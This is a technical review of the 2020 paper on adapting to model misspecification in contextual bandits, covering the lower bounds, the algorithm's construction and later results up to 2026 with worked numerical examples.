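# "Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits" by Foster, Gentile, Mohri and Zimmert (2020)

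## Contextual bandits with a wrong model: the lower bounds of 2019 and the question they left open

In each round of a contextual bandit problem, a learner sees some information about the situation (the context), picks one of the available actions, and observes only that action's outcome. Companies use contextual bandit algorithms to choose advertisements and recommendations, and researchers have applied them in health services. Most of the efficient algorithms predict outcomes with a model, and their guarantees hold only if the model is exactly right. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster et al., 2020) gave the first efficient general-purpose method whose losses grow with the model's error at the best possible rate, and the method needs no advance estimate of that error. The paper answered a question raised by a few results from late 2019.

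News recommendation is the standard example of a contextual bandit problem. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) studies the Today Module, the panel of featured stories on the Yahoo! front page. For each visitor, the algorithm uses a description of the visitor to choose one article to feature from a pool that human editors refresh every hour. We see whether the visitor clicks on that article, but not whether they would have clicked on another. The algorithm therefore has to feature some articles that look mediocre; otherwise it would never return to a good article that happened to get few clicks at first. Li and colleagues tested their algorithm, LinUCB, by replaying logs of traffic in which Yahoo! had picked articles at random. LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored who the visitor was.

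The usual measure of performance is regret, which is the total expected reward of the best action in every round minus the total expected reward of the actions the learner picked. The best action depends on the context, so in the news case it is the best article for each visitor, not the single most popular one. Li and colleagues count rewards (a click is worth 1), as do the lower-bound papers below. Foster and colleagues count losses and reverse the subtraction, which gives the same regret.

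A learner that treats thousands of actions separately needs a great many rounds. A common remedy is a linear model. In each context, every action has a vector a of d features, and the model takes the action's mean reward to be the inner product ⟨a, θ⟩, where θ is a vector of d unknown coefficients. Trying one action then gives the learner information about the others, and the best achievable regret over T rounds is of order d√T, however many actions there are. Li and colleagues described each reader with six features, which were a constant and five degrees of membership in clusters of similar readers.

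The d√T guarantee depends on realizability, the assumption that the true mean rewards belong to the learner's model class. For a linear model, this means that some θ gives every mean reward exactly, which is unrealistic when only six numbers describe each reader. Uniform misspecification relaxes the assumption by requiring only that some θ predict the mean reward of every action in every context to within ε, the misspecification level.

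When predictions are off by ε, the regret over T rounds can grow by about εT√d, which is √d times the total prediction error εT.

An earlier paper, *Misspecified Linear Bandits* by Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), proved that any algorithm with the optimal d√T regret on exactly linear problems has regret proportional to T on some problem where a single action departs from the linear model. Such an algorithm rarely plays actions that look bad, so among roughly √T of them there is one that it plays only a few times. If that action's reward is raised until it is the best, the algorithm's behaviour hardly changes. This argument uses a large departure, so it leaves open what happens when the model is only slightly wrong.

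### A good action inside the model's error

In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) studied the small-error case for reinforcement learning, where actions also change the situation the learner faces next. Their hard problem is a binary tree with one rewarding state somewhere in the bottom level, and features that predict the value of every choice to within a small error. The features don't help the learner find the rewarding state, which can take a number of attempts exponential in the tree's depth, even if the learner knows the tree's layout.

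*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2020) removes the tree. Its version has k actions and no noise, so trying an action once reveals its reward. The argument then rests on a fact about high-dimensional space. In d dimensions, at most d vectors can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but exponentially many can be nearly perpendicular. Specifically, whenever d ≥ 8 log(k)/ε² (with the natural logarithm), there exist k unit vectors whose pairwise inner products all lie between −ε and ε. Vectors drawn at random have this property with non-negligible probability.

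Suppose each action has one of these vectors as its features. One action, a\*, has reward 1, and all the others have reward 0. The linear model with θ = a\* predicts every reward to within ε. Its prediction for a\* is ⟨a\*, a\*⟩ = 1, which is exact. Its prediction for any other action b is ⟨b, a\*⟩, which is at most ε in absolute value, while the true reward is 0. The same holds whichever action has reward 1, and the features are identical in all k cases, so a learner cannot rule out any of the k candidates from the features and ε alone.

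It therefore sees only zeros until it tries a\*. If it tries the k actions in random order, it is equally likely to find a\* on any try from the first to the k-th, so it needs (k+1)/2 tries on average. No other order does better in the worst case, because a zero doesn't help identify which of the remaining actions is a\*. This is Proposition 3.2 of Lattimore and colleagues.

To get from there to regret, let the good action pay a smaller amount δ, and find the largest δ that the model's error can conceal. For given d and k, feature vectors exist whose overlaps are at most √(8 log k/(d−1)). Taking θ = δa\* makes the prediction for a\* exact again and leaves every other prediction within δ·√(8 log k/(d−1)) of zero. Setting that equal to ε gives

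δ = ε·√((d−1)/(8 log k)).

(The published proof prints δ without the factor ε, which would make the model's error 1 instead of ε.) Every round before the learner first tries a\* costs δ, and the rewards in those rounds look the same whichever action a\* is. The learner misses it for about min(T, (k−1)/2) rounds, so for some choice of a\*

regret ≥ ε·min(T, (k−1)/2)·√((d−1)/(8 log k)).

That is their Theorem F.1, with T in place of their n for the number of rounds. The count of misses is exact once T reaches k−1. For shorter runs the expected number is lower, at worst about 3/4 of that count, which does not affect the order of growth. When k is comparable to T, the bound is of order ε√d·T up to a logarithmic factor. Foster and colleagues call this term the "price of misspecification", since it adds to the d√T regret incurred even with a perfect model.

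With 2,765 features, a million actions can have feature vectors with overlaps of at most 0.2. If ε = 0.01, the hidden action can then have a reward of 0.01/0.2 = 0.05 while every other action has a reward of zero. The model is accurate to within 0.01 for every action, but the learner still has to find the good one by trial, which takes about half a million tries and loses about 25,000 in reward.

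### How much the features are worth

How much this matters depends on where the features come from. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, liken the construction to finding a needle in a haystack and point out that its features are useless. Someone could write them down without knowing anything about the rewards, so they cannot help to locate the hidden reward. When that reward is 1, the lower bound requires ε√d ≥ √(8 log k). Van Roy and Dong also show that when ε√d ≤ 1/100, a learner can come within 1/4 of the best action in a number of trials proportional to d, apart from a logarithmic factor. Their intuition is that a few features can achieve a small error only if they are informative, whereas a large number can achieve the same error by sheer quantity.

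Du and colleagues were more pessimistic. Their construction works with random vectors, so almost all feature extractors make the tree problem hard, and they suggest that the difficulty may arise in practice. The two readings are compatible, but Van Roy and Dong's seems to describe deployed systems better. Random features are nearly always useless, and nobody deploys them; Li and colleagues derived theirs from a model of earlier clicks. The lower bound does establish that, when d is large, knowing that features are accurate to within ε is not enough to tell useful ones from useless ones.

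Lattimore and colleagues also proved that a learner never has to lose more than a factor of order √d, whatever the features. Their method tries a small, well-spread set of actions and extrapolates to the others. It chooses the set using a design, which assigns weights ρ(a), summing to 1, to some of the actions. If G = Σ ρ(a)aaᵀ, then bᵀG⁻¹b measures the uncertainty of a least-squares prediction for action b. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some design keeps this quantity to at most d for every action. If the limit is relaxed to 2d, a design with at most 4d log log d + 16 actions is enough.

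The learner tries those actions, fits the coefficients by weighted least squares, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Model errors of size ε in the observed rewards shift the prediction for b by at most

ε·Σ ρ(a)|bᵀG⁻¹a| ≤ ε·√(bᵀG⁻¹b) ≤ ε√(2d).

When we include the model's own error at b, every prediction is within ε(1+√(2d)) of the truth, and the chosen action's reward is within twice that amount of the best. With 20 features and ε = 0.01, about 104 tries are enough to find an action within 0.15 of the best, whether there are a million actions or a billion. In the needle example, the same formula guarantees only an action within 1.5 of the best, which is thirty times the needle's reward, so the two results do not conflict.

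For some feature sets, a learner needs at least ½·exp((d−1)ε²/(8δ²)) tries to find an action within δ of the best. This bound is exponential in d when δ is close to ε, and trivial when δ is around ε√d.

These are worst cases over all possible features, but Lattimore and colleagues also give bounds for a particular set of features. Suppose the learner may try q actions. Each choice of q actions has a worst-case ratio, which is the greatest ratio, over all linear functions, of the function's largest value on all actions to its largest value on those q. The quantity λ_q is the smallest worst-case ratio that any choice of q actions achieves. With q tries a learner can estimate every reward to within about ε(1+2λ_q), and no learner can guarantee ε(1+λ_q). When the features let a few actions represent the rest, λ_q is small and the model's error does little harm.

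For noisy rewards over many rounds, the learner applies the same idea in phases. In each phase, it samples the surviving actions according to a design, discards those that look clearly worse, and doubles the number of samples for the next phase. Its regret is at most a constant times √(dT log(kT)) + ε√d·T log T, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when k is comparable to T. The algorithm doesn't use ε, but it requires the set of actions to be the same in every round.

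The extra factor of √d comes from searching for the best action, not from predicting rewards. As Lattimore and colleagues note, a supervised learner that fits n examples from some distribution has average squared error of order d/n + ε² on fresh examples from the same distribution, with no d multiplying the ε². In the first version of the same paper, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) showed that a learner predicting rewards round by round does just as well, even when an adversary picks the order of the actions.

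The needle example shows why. A model that predicts zero for every action is wrong by 0.05 on one action in a million, so its average error is tiny, but for a bandit learner the maximum error matters. The learner also favors the actions it predicts are best, so its predictions must be accurate on a different distribution from the one that supplied the data. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows how much such a shift can hurt least squares. If the new distribution puts up to C times as much weight on some inputs as the training distribution did, the squared error due to misspecification can rise from ε² to about Cε², and more data will not reduce it.

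### When the actions change from round to round

Elimination does not carry over to the contextual case. Editors add and remove articles, every visitor brings new feature vectors, and there is no fixed list from which to strike things off. The standard choice here is LinUCB, which picks the action with the highest plausible reward. Suppose the learner has so far played actions X₁, …, X_t and received rewards Y₁, …, Y_t. LinUCB computes G = I + ΣX_sX_sᵀ and the estimate θ̂ = G⁻¹ΣX_sY_s, and then picks the action a with the largest value of

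⟨a, θ̂⟩ + β·√(aᵀG⁻¹a).

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks in directions the learner has often tried. Its multiplier β grows slowly with T. The bonus accounts for noise but not for a wrong model.

Lattimore and colleagues give an example with two features and no noise in which this omission is ruinous. The true coefficients are θ = (1/2, −1/2). For the first T/2 rounds the learner has no choice: the only action is (ε, 0) in odd rounds and (0, ε) in even rounds. By the linear formula these should pay ε/2 and −ε/2. The misspecification subtracts ε from the reward of (ε, 0) and adds ε to that of (0, ε), so the learner observes −ε/2 and +ε/2. The coefficients (−1/2, 1/2) fit those observations perfectly. After T/4 observations of each action the estimate is

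θ̂ = (−x, x), with x = (Tε²/8)/(1 + Tε²/4),

and x approaches 1/2 as T grows. LinUCB has learned both coefficients with the wrong sign, and because a linear model fits everything it has seen, the data contain no sign of trouble.

In the second half, the learner chooses between (2, 1) and (0, 0). The model is exact for both, so the true reward is 2·½ − ½ = 1/2 for (2, 1) and 0 for (0, 0). But the learner predicts −2x + x = −x for (2, 1), which is close to −1/2 (the paper prints −1). By now the bonus is too small to make up the difference, so the learner picks (0, 0). It learns nothing from an action whose features are all zero, so it makes the same choice in every remaining round.

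The loss is 1/2 per round over T/2 rounds, or T/4. The paper prints n/2, twice the correct figure, but its conclusion still holds because T/4 does not shrink as ε does. With ε = 0.01 and a hundred million rounds, the bonus for (2, 1) is about 0.42 and the prediction is −0.50. LinUCB then loses 25 million, while ε√d·T is 1.4 million. A smaller ε and a longer run can make the ratio between the two arbitrarily large.

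Adding a second bonus, ε·Σ|aᵀG⁻¹X_s|, summed over past rounds, fixes the algorithm. This bonus is the most that errors of size ε in the past rewards can have shifted the prediction for a. In the example it is almost 3 for (2, 1), which is enough to make the learner try that action and discover its reward. The regret of the repaired algorithm is of order d√T·log T + εT√(d log T), which is the rate one would hope for. But the bonus depends on ε, so the algorithm has to be given a value for it. If that value is far too low, the original failure can return, and if it is too high, the learner explores for longer than it should.

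Some tasks require an upper bound on the misspecification. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025), where ε is a tolerance rather than the model's error, studies a learner that must eventually stop and certify which actions are nearly best. Without such a bound, this learner is in effect no better off than one with no features. Minimizing regret is less demanding because the learner never has to certify anything, and phased elimination already worked without knowing ε for a fixed set of actions. Lattimore and colleagues knew of no algorithm that did the same for a changing set. They left open whether a learner that meets new actions in every round, and does not know ε, can still keep its regret to about d√T + ε√d·T.

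## The 2020 algorithm: adapting to an error of unknown size

Foster and colleagues answered Lattimore and colleagues' question with an algorithm that achieves this rate when ε is unknown. The algorithm uses an existing regression method to make predictions, then converts them into probabilities for the actions. It runs several copies of itself, each tuned to a different guess of ε. The paper counts losses, so lower numbers are better from here on.

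### Predictions from an online oracle

The paper models the mean loss of action a in context x as ⟨a, f(x)⟩, where f comes from a class of functions the user picks. The loss is linear in the action's features, but f(x) can depend on x in any way, for example through a neural network. If f(x) is the same vector θ in every context, this is the linear model again. If the K actions share no features, f(x) is a list of K predicted losses.

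An online regression oracle supplies the predictions. In each round it receives the context and outputs a vector of coefficients, then receives the learner's action and the loss of that action. Its total squared error may exceed that of the best f in the class, chosen with hindsight, by at most Reg_Sq. *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) introduced this requirement for contextual bandits. It must hold for every sequence of contexts and actions, because the oracle's early predictions influence which actions the learner plays later. For linear models, a standard method called the online Newton step achieves a Reg_Sq of order d log T.

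Foster and colleagues also use a milder measure of model error than the uniform one. If μ(a, x) is the true mean loss, the average misspecification level is

ε_T = min over f of √( (1/T)·Σ_t max_a (⟨a, f(x_t)⟩ − μ(a, x_t))² ).

This is the root mean square, over the rounds that occur, of the model's largest error on any available action. A model that is off by 0.5 in one round out of a hundred and exact in the rest has a uniform misspecification of 0.5 but an average misspecification of 0.05. The maximum over actions is still needed because of cases like the needle problem. In the rest of this section, ε is the average misspecification.

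### From predictions to probabilities

Foster and Rakhlin's algorithm, SquareCB, handles K separate actions. It uses inverse gap weighting, a rule that Abe and Long proposed in 1999. If b is the action with the lowest predicted loss, every other action a gets the probability

p(a) = 1 / (K + γ·(predicted loss of a − predicted loss of b)),

and b gets the remainder. With predicted losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and γ = 20, the second action gets 1/(3+2) = 0.200, the third gets 1/(3+8) ≈ 0.091, and the first gets about 0.709. A larger γ means less exploration: at γ = 200 the second and third actions get only 4% and 1%.

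To see why this works, suppose that in each round an opponent chooses the true losses after seeing the predictions and the probabilities. The opponent's score is the learner's expected regret minus γ/4 times the expected squared prediction error on the action played. If the score never exceeds c, the total regret is at most cT plus γ/4 times the total squared error, which the oracle's guarantee limits. Inverse gap weighting ensures that c is at most 2K/γ. An action that looks bad can turn out to be the best only if its prediction is badly wrong, and the squared error is then large enough to matter in expectation even though the learner seldom plays that action.

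The argument does not use the structure of the model class, which only the oracle has to handle. A later monograph, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), builds on the same principle for structured bandits and reinforcement learning.

Foster and colleagues found the probabilities that solve this game exactly. They are the ones that minimize

Σ p(a)·(predicted loss of a) − (1/γ)·Σ log p(a).

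The second part is a log-barrier, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. The solution is p(a) = 1/(λ + γ·predicted loss of a), with λ set so that the probabilities sum to one. For the three actions above, this gives about 0.619, 0.277 and 0.104. The opponent's highest score is then (K−1)/γ = 0.1, whichever action it makes the best. Under inverse gap weighting, the opponent can reach 0.156 by making the second or third action the best. Inverse gap weighting approximates the log-barrier solution by fixing λ in advance and giving the leftover probability to b.

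With a handful of actions, the exact solution improves only the constants. Its main value is that it generalizes to large action sets. Instead of the separate logarithms, the log-determinant barrier uses the covariance matrix of the features of the action played:

minimize ⟨ā, θ̂⟩ − (1/γ)·log det Cov(a),

where ā is the average action under the chosen probabilities and θ̂ is the oracle's prediction. The determinant is zero if the played actions never vary in some direction, so the rule has to explore every direction of the feature space but not every action. When the actions share no features, the determinant is proportional to the product of the probabilities, and the log-barrier comes back. When θ̂ = 0, the problem is a classical one in experimental design, closely related to the designs that Lattimore and colleagues used for a fixed set of actions. The opponent's score is now at most d/γ,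 even with infinitely many actions.

If ε is known, the regret bound follows by adding up the rounds. The regret is at most dT/γ, plus γ/4 times the total squared distance between the oracle's predictions and those of the best model, plus 2εT for the difference between the best model and the truth. The oracle's predictions can differ from the best model's because of its own regret or because it has fitted the model's errors, and the expected total squared distance is at most 2Reg_Sq + 4ε²T. Therefore

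regret ≤ dT/γ + γ·(Reg_Sq/2 + ε²T) + 2εT.

Raising γ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The two are equal at γ = √(dT/(Reg_Sq/2 + ε²T)), which gives

regret ≤ √(2dT·Reg_Sq) + 2ε√d·T + 2εT.

The factor √d in the price of misspecification comes from balancing dT/γ, the cost of exploring d directions, against γε²T, the cost of trusting a model that is wrong by ε. (The paper prints the tuning as √(dT/(Reg_Sq + ε)), without the square and the T. Foster and Rakhlin's formula for K actions has 2ε²T in that place.)

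### Choosing among guesses of ε

The right γ depends on ε, and the learner has no obvious way to estimate ε. It sees one noisy loss per round, so its prediction errors mix noise with model error, and the largest model errors may belong to actions it rarely plays. The usual remedy for an unknown constant is to start with a low guess, then double it and restart whenever the data contradict it, but here the data may never contradict a guess that is too low. In the LinUCB example of the previous section, the linear model fitted all the observations while the learner was losing 1/2 per round.

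Foster and colleagues therefore run ⌊log T⌋ copies of the method above side by side, with copy m tuned to the guess ε'_m = exp(−m). For a million rounds there are 13 copies, with guesses from 0.37 down to about 0.000002. A copy's guess multiplies the regret due to misspecification by roughly ε'_m/ε + ε/ε'_m, which is 2 when the guess is exact. If ε = 0.01, the copies with guesses of 0.018 and 0.0067 have factors of 2.4 and 2.2, so either works well. The copy with a guess of 0.37 has a factor of 37.

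In each round, a master algorithm picks one copy at random, and only that copy plays and learns. Agarwal, Luo and colleagues (2016) explain in *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* why a bandit algorithm that treats the copies as its actions can fail as the master. A copy that explores a lot at first performs poorly, so the master stops choosing it, and the copy never collects the data it needs to improve. They give an example with two algorithms where one would have constant regret if run alone, but every master that combines them has regret proportional to T.

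Agarwal and colleagues' own master, CORRAL, works for base algorithms that tolerate importance weights. When a copy is chosen with probability q, its losses in that round are multiplied by 1/q, which makes up on average for the rounds in which it isn't chosen. The whole system's regret is the master's regret relative to any one copy, plus that copy's importance-weighted regret. The second part can be very large if the master has given the copy a tiny probability. But CORRAL's regret relative to a copy includes a negative term whose size grows with ρ, the largest weight the copy has received. This term can cancel the increase in the copy's regret if the master's learning rate suits R, the regret the copy would have by itself. They set the rate to at most 1/(40R log T).

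This is a serious obstacle for most problems, because the user does not know R. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) describes a case in which the unknown amount of corruption multiplies the regret of the base algorithms, so the original CORRAL cannot be tuned. In *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems*, Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues (2020) proved that if the best base algorithm's regret grows as T^x and the master doesn't know x, the master's regret grows at a faster rate on some problems. *Universal and data-adaptive algorithms for model selection in linear contextual bandits* (2021) lists further impossibility results for bandits without contexts.

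Misspecification is an exception because ε enters the regret in a harmless way. Suppose a copy runs in a fraction p of the rounds and we scale its regret back up by 1/p:

(1/p)·(d√(pT) + ε√d·pT) = d√(T/p) + ε√d·T.

A copy learns more slowly with less data, but the regret per round from a wrong model doesn't depend on how much data the copy has. So p affects only the term that doesn't involve ε.

Theorem 3 of Foster and colleagues makes this precise for their copies. The importance-weighted regret of copy m is at most

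(3/2)·E[√ρ]·√(dT·Reg_Sq) + ((ε'_m/ε + ε/ε'_m)·√d + 2)·εT.

Each copy passes its data to the oracle with weight γ/q and sets γ to the smaller of √d/ε'_m and √(dT/(ρ·Reg_Sq)). The oracle's guarantee scales with the largest weight on any single example, which is at most γρ, so the oracle's term in the regret bound grows with ρ. Lowering γ as ρ rises limits this growth to √ρ. The model's squared error is summed over rounds, and each round's error is multiplied by 1/q with probability q and by zero otherwise. The multiplier averages to one, so the sum does not depend on ρ in expectation.

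An ordinary oracle can handle the weights if the copy passes it each example with probability proportional to the example's weight, and restarts it when a weight exceeds the current limit. In the paper's proof, this multiplies Reg_Sq by at most four, though the theorem states the same bound.

CORRAL would work as the master, but Foster and colleagues designed a simpler one that saves some logarithmic factors. Whenever a copy's probability reaches a new low, their "hedged" master subtracts a credit from the copy's recorded losses, so that the total credit follows R√ρ for a chosen R. Measured against the copy's actual losses, the master's regret is at most

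4√(2MT) + (2√M − E[√ρ])·R,

where M is the number of copies. The credits add only 2√M·R because the master grants them to copies that it rarely follows. With R = (3/2)·√(dT·Reg_Sq), the negative part exactly cancels the first term of Theorem 3. This R contains d, T and the oracle's regret, but not ε. *Bypassing the Simulator* (2023) later used a variant of CORRAL in a similar way, with guesses of the total error εT that double from one copy to the next.

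### What the guarantee is worth

Adding the two bounds gives Theorem 1. For every sequence of contexts and action sets fixed in advance, the regret is of order

√(dT·Reg_Sq·log T) + ε√d·T.

For linear models, this bound becomes d√T·log T + ε√d·T (Corollary 1). It matches the previous section's lower bound up to logarithmic factors when the number of actions is comparable to T.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret bound has a learning term, d√T, and a model-error term, ε√d·T, which are equal when T = d/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.01, this happens after a million rounds, when each term is 100,000. After a hundred million rounds, the learning term is one million and the model-error term is ten million. A slightly wrong model therefore makes little difference in short runs, but its error accounts for most of the bound in long ones. Halving ε quadruples the number of rounds it takes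 for the two terms to become equal.

Pacchiano and colleagues independently reached the same rate for the case where action sets are random draws from a fixed distribution. Zimmert is an author of both papers. Pacchiano and colleagues run copies of LinUCB with different values of ε under a master algorithm, using a wrapper that lets almost any bandit algorithm run this way without modification. The method of Foster and colleagues does not require random contexts, and it also covers models that are not linear in the context.

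The theorem also applies to corrupted data. If the losses in C of the T rounds are arbitrary, the average misspecification is at most about √(C/T), and the extra regret is of order √(CT), ignoring the dimension. With 100 corrupted rounds in a million, √(CT) is 10,000. Algorithms designed for corruption typically have extra regret proportional to C, so the new guarantee is much weaker when corruption is rare.

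The result has other limits. An adversary may choose the contexts and action sets, but not in response to the learner's choices. The user must supply T and a bound on the oracle's regret. The guarantee is for expected regret, so a single run may do worse. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) credits later work with a high-probability version for contexts drawn independently from one distribution.

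The regret bound holds even with infinitely many actions, but the run time grows in proportion to the number of actions. The published method for the log-determinant problem adds one action at a time to the distribution and takes about d⁴ operations per available action, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 100 features and 1,000 actions, the worst case is around 10¹¹ operations per round.

The reviews of Foster and colleagues' paper at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, were favorable, but two of the four reviewers asked for experiments. One wanted a comparison with methods that assume an exact model or a known ε, and the other noted that the paper described the algorithm as suitable for practical use. The published version has no experiments. *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits* (2021) reports that SquareCB with a linear model had been the strongest non-adaptive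 method in earlier tests. That is encouraging for the base algorithm but doesn't test the master. Pacchiano and colleagues simulated misspecification with two features and 50 actions, but their master chose between LinUCB and a method that ignores features, not between guesses of ε. It is therefore still unclear whether 13 copies that share one stream of data learn fast enough to be useful in practice.

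Another reviewer noted that misspecification adds ε√K·T to SquareCB's regret, which is smaller than ε√d·T when there are few actions, and asked whether the method could achieve the smaller of the two. Theorem 4 of the published paper essentially achieves this. It replaces d with the average dimension of the action sets, and K actions span at most K−1 dimensions after removing the features they share. In news recommendation, for example, the visitor's features are the same for every article, so they don't add to the dimension. Doubling does work for this quantity, because the learner can observe the dimension of each action set. The oracle's own regret may still depend on d.

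The remaining objection was that the regret still grows linearly in T. In the example with 100 features, the bound allows a loss of about ε√d = 0.1 every round, ten times the model's error, and the reviewer asked whether a wrong model always does this much harm in practice. The needle problem shows that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case. Later papers, including *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025), look for kinds of model error that do less damage.

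## Later results, 2021 to 2026: weaker requirements and cheaper errors

The 2020 algorithm needs an online oracle and a master algorithm. Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles*, replace both with an offline oracle when the contexts are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The offline oracle can be any procedure with a known error rate that fits a model to a batch of data. Like most of the later papers, this one measures rewards, so higher numbers are better again.

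### How good choices spoil the data

They start from FALCON+, which Simchi-Levi and Xu proposed in 2020 for well-specified models. It divides the rounds into epochs that double in length. At the end of each epoch, it fits a model to that epoch's data, then uses the model to choose actions in the next epoch by inverse gap weighting, with γ increasing from epoch to epoch.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran FALCON+ on a problem with two actions and a context x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first action has a mean reward of 1 when x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the second always has a mean reward of 0.5. Each action's mean reward is modeled as a straight line in x. When the learner picks actions at random, the best line for the first action is −0.25 + 1.5x, which crosses 0.5 at x = 0.5. The model is therefore off by as much as 0.5, but it always ranks the better action first.

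Over 50 simulated runs, average regret fell at first and then began to rise. Within single runs, it swung between very low and very high levels from epoch to epoch. Once FALCON+ has a good model, it rarely picks the first action unless x is above 0.5. Nearly all the new data on that action then come from contexts where its reward is 1, so the next fitted line is nearly flat at 1. This model predicts that the first action is best everywhere, and the algorithm incurs regret of 1/2 in about half of the rounds. Those mistakes supply the missing data, so the next model is good again and the cycle repeats. Because γ keeps growing, the algorithm does less and less of the random exploration that could break the cycle.

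The repaired algorithm, Safe-FALCON, also checks whether its total reward is too low. For each past epoch, it computes a lower confidence bound on the average reward of the policy it used. It multiplies the highest bound by the number of rounds so far, then subtracts an allowance for noise and for the regret FALCON+ could have had with an exact model. If the total reward falls below this threshold, Safe-FALCON stops fitting models and uses the policy with the highest lower bound for the rest of the run.

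In early epochs, the oracle's estimation error is larger than the model's own error, so the algorithm does as well as it would with a correct model, and its regret per round keeps falling. With K actions, the last policy from this period has regret of about ε√K per round. If the alarm never sounds, the algorithm's average reward must be nearly as high as that policy's. If it sounds, the algorithm returns to a policy that is about as good or better. The total regret is therefore of order εT√K, plus the regret of FALCON+ with an exact model.

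Here ε² is the mean squared error of the best-fitting model in the class, under whichever policy makes that error largest. The policies considered are those that a model in the class can produce. This ε is never larger than the 2020 paper's average misspecification, if that is averaged over the context distribution, because the best-fitting model may differ from one policy to another.

In the simulated problem, ε is 0.25. Even without the proof's constant of about 20, the bound allows a loss of 0.35 per round, while always picking the same action loses only 0.25. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee here, and the evidence has to come from the simulation, where Safe-FALCON detected the misspecification some time after the twelfth epoch and its regret did not rise again.

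Krishnamurthy and colleagues also proved that ε√K·T is the best possible rate for methods of this type. Suppose there are K equally likely kinds of context, each with its own good action, which gives a reward of α while the others give none. If the models ignore the context, the learner's choices do too, and its average reward is α/K per round instead of α. With ten actions and α = 0.5, ε is 0.15 and the loss is 0.45 per round, which equals ε√(K−1). More rounds do not reduce this loss, unlike in the needle problem. The learner fails only because it is limited to policies its models can express. It would soon find the good actions if it kept a separate record for each kind of context.

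Safe-FALCON gives up some generality for simplicity. It does not handle contexts chosen by an adversary, the number of actions must be finite, and the user must know how fast the oracle's error shrinks with more data. The algorithm also stops learning permanently after the alarm, which the authors say could be improved. It does not need ε, and its guarantee holds with high probability, not only on average.

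### Keeping greedy choices out of the fit

For linear models, Takemura and colleagues showed in 2021 that a variant of SupLinUCB, an algorithm from 2011, achieves nearly the 2020 rate without a master algorithm and without knowing ε. The result was surprising because LinUCB fails under the same conditions and SupLinUCB was designed to solve a technical problem unrelated to misspecification. *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Vial, Parulekar and colleagues, 2021) explains why it works.

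They begin with a simpler rule that has a fixed threshold Γ. If any action's uncertainty √(aᵀG⁻¹a) exceeds Γ, the learner tries the most uncertain action and adds the outcome to its data. Otherwise, it picks the action with the highest predicted reward and does not record the outcome. The fit therefore excludes the greedy rounds, which skewed the data for FALCON+.

The rule also limits the damage from model error, as a calculation by Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, shows. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the learner records at most d/Γ² rounds, because each one reduces the uncertainty. Errors of size ε in n recorded rewards can shift a prediction by at most ε√n times its uncertainty. Once every uncertainty is below Γ, the shift is at most

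ε·√(d/Γ²)·Γ = ε√d,

however long the run is.

The remaining difficulty is choosing Γ. If it is too high, the learner stops exploring while its predictions are still poor, and if it is too low, it explores longer than the model's accuracy justifies. SupLinUCB uses the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each with its own data. At each level, it discards only the actions that look clearly worse than the best and passes the rest to the next. A low threshold requires about 1/Γ² rounds of exploration, but the actions that reach that level differ in reward by only about Γ, so the exploration adds about 1/Γ to the regret. With a lowest threshold of about 1/√T, this regret is of order √T.

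### Errors that are small next to the gap

All of these bounds still contain a term proportional to T. Zhang and colleagues remove it by assuming that, in every round, every suboptimal action is worse than the best by at least a gap Δ. If ε√d is well below Δ, the model's errors cannot make a worse action look better than the best one, and the learner eventually stops making mistakes. With high probability, its regret is then at most of order d²/Δ, regardless of T. The single-threshold method requires Δ to set Γ to about Δ/√d, but SupLinUCB requires neither Δ nor ε.

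The needle problem gives the matching lower bound. In the example with 2,765 features and ε = 0.01, the gap Δ is 0.05 while ε√d is 0.53. Zhang and colleagues prove that when ε√d exceeds Δ by a logarithmic factor, the features don't help on some problems. On these problems, a learner with fewer rounds than actions loses about Δ per round, and a learner with more rounds might as well treat the actions separately.

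The gap condition is hard to satisfy in contextual problems because Δ is the smallest gap over all rounds. Among millions of visitors to a news site, some will be almost indifferent between two articles, and one such visitor is enough to make Δ tiny. SupLinUCB's general guarantee, with its ε√d·T term, still holds in that case.

Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on 100 actions with 16 features, a gap of about 0.18 and ε = 0.02. The table gives the average regret over eight runs of 10,000 rounds each.

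| Method | Total regret | Regret in the last 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold, Γ = 0.05 | 236 | 0 |
| Plain LinUCB | 405 | 4.9 |
| LinUCB with the extra bonus for known ε | 433 | 1.8 |
| SupLinUCB | 748 | 0 |

SupLinUCB had nearly twice the regret of plain LinUCB. If LinUCB kept accumulating regret at its final rate, SupLinUCB would need roughly 70,000 more rounds to catch up. The single threshold did best, but it depends on a good value of Γ. With Γ at 0.13, its average regret was about 1,790. The extra bonus proposed by Lattimore and colleagues was impractical because it took more than seven hours to run, while the other methods in the table took about half a minute or less.

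These results are also better than the theory predicts. With the constants in the theorem, ε would have to be below 0.0001 for the guarantee to apply to this problem.

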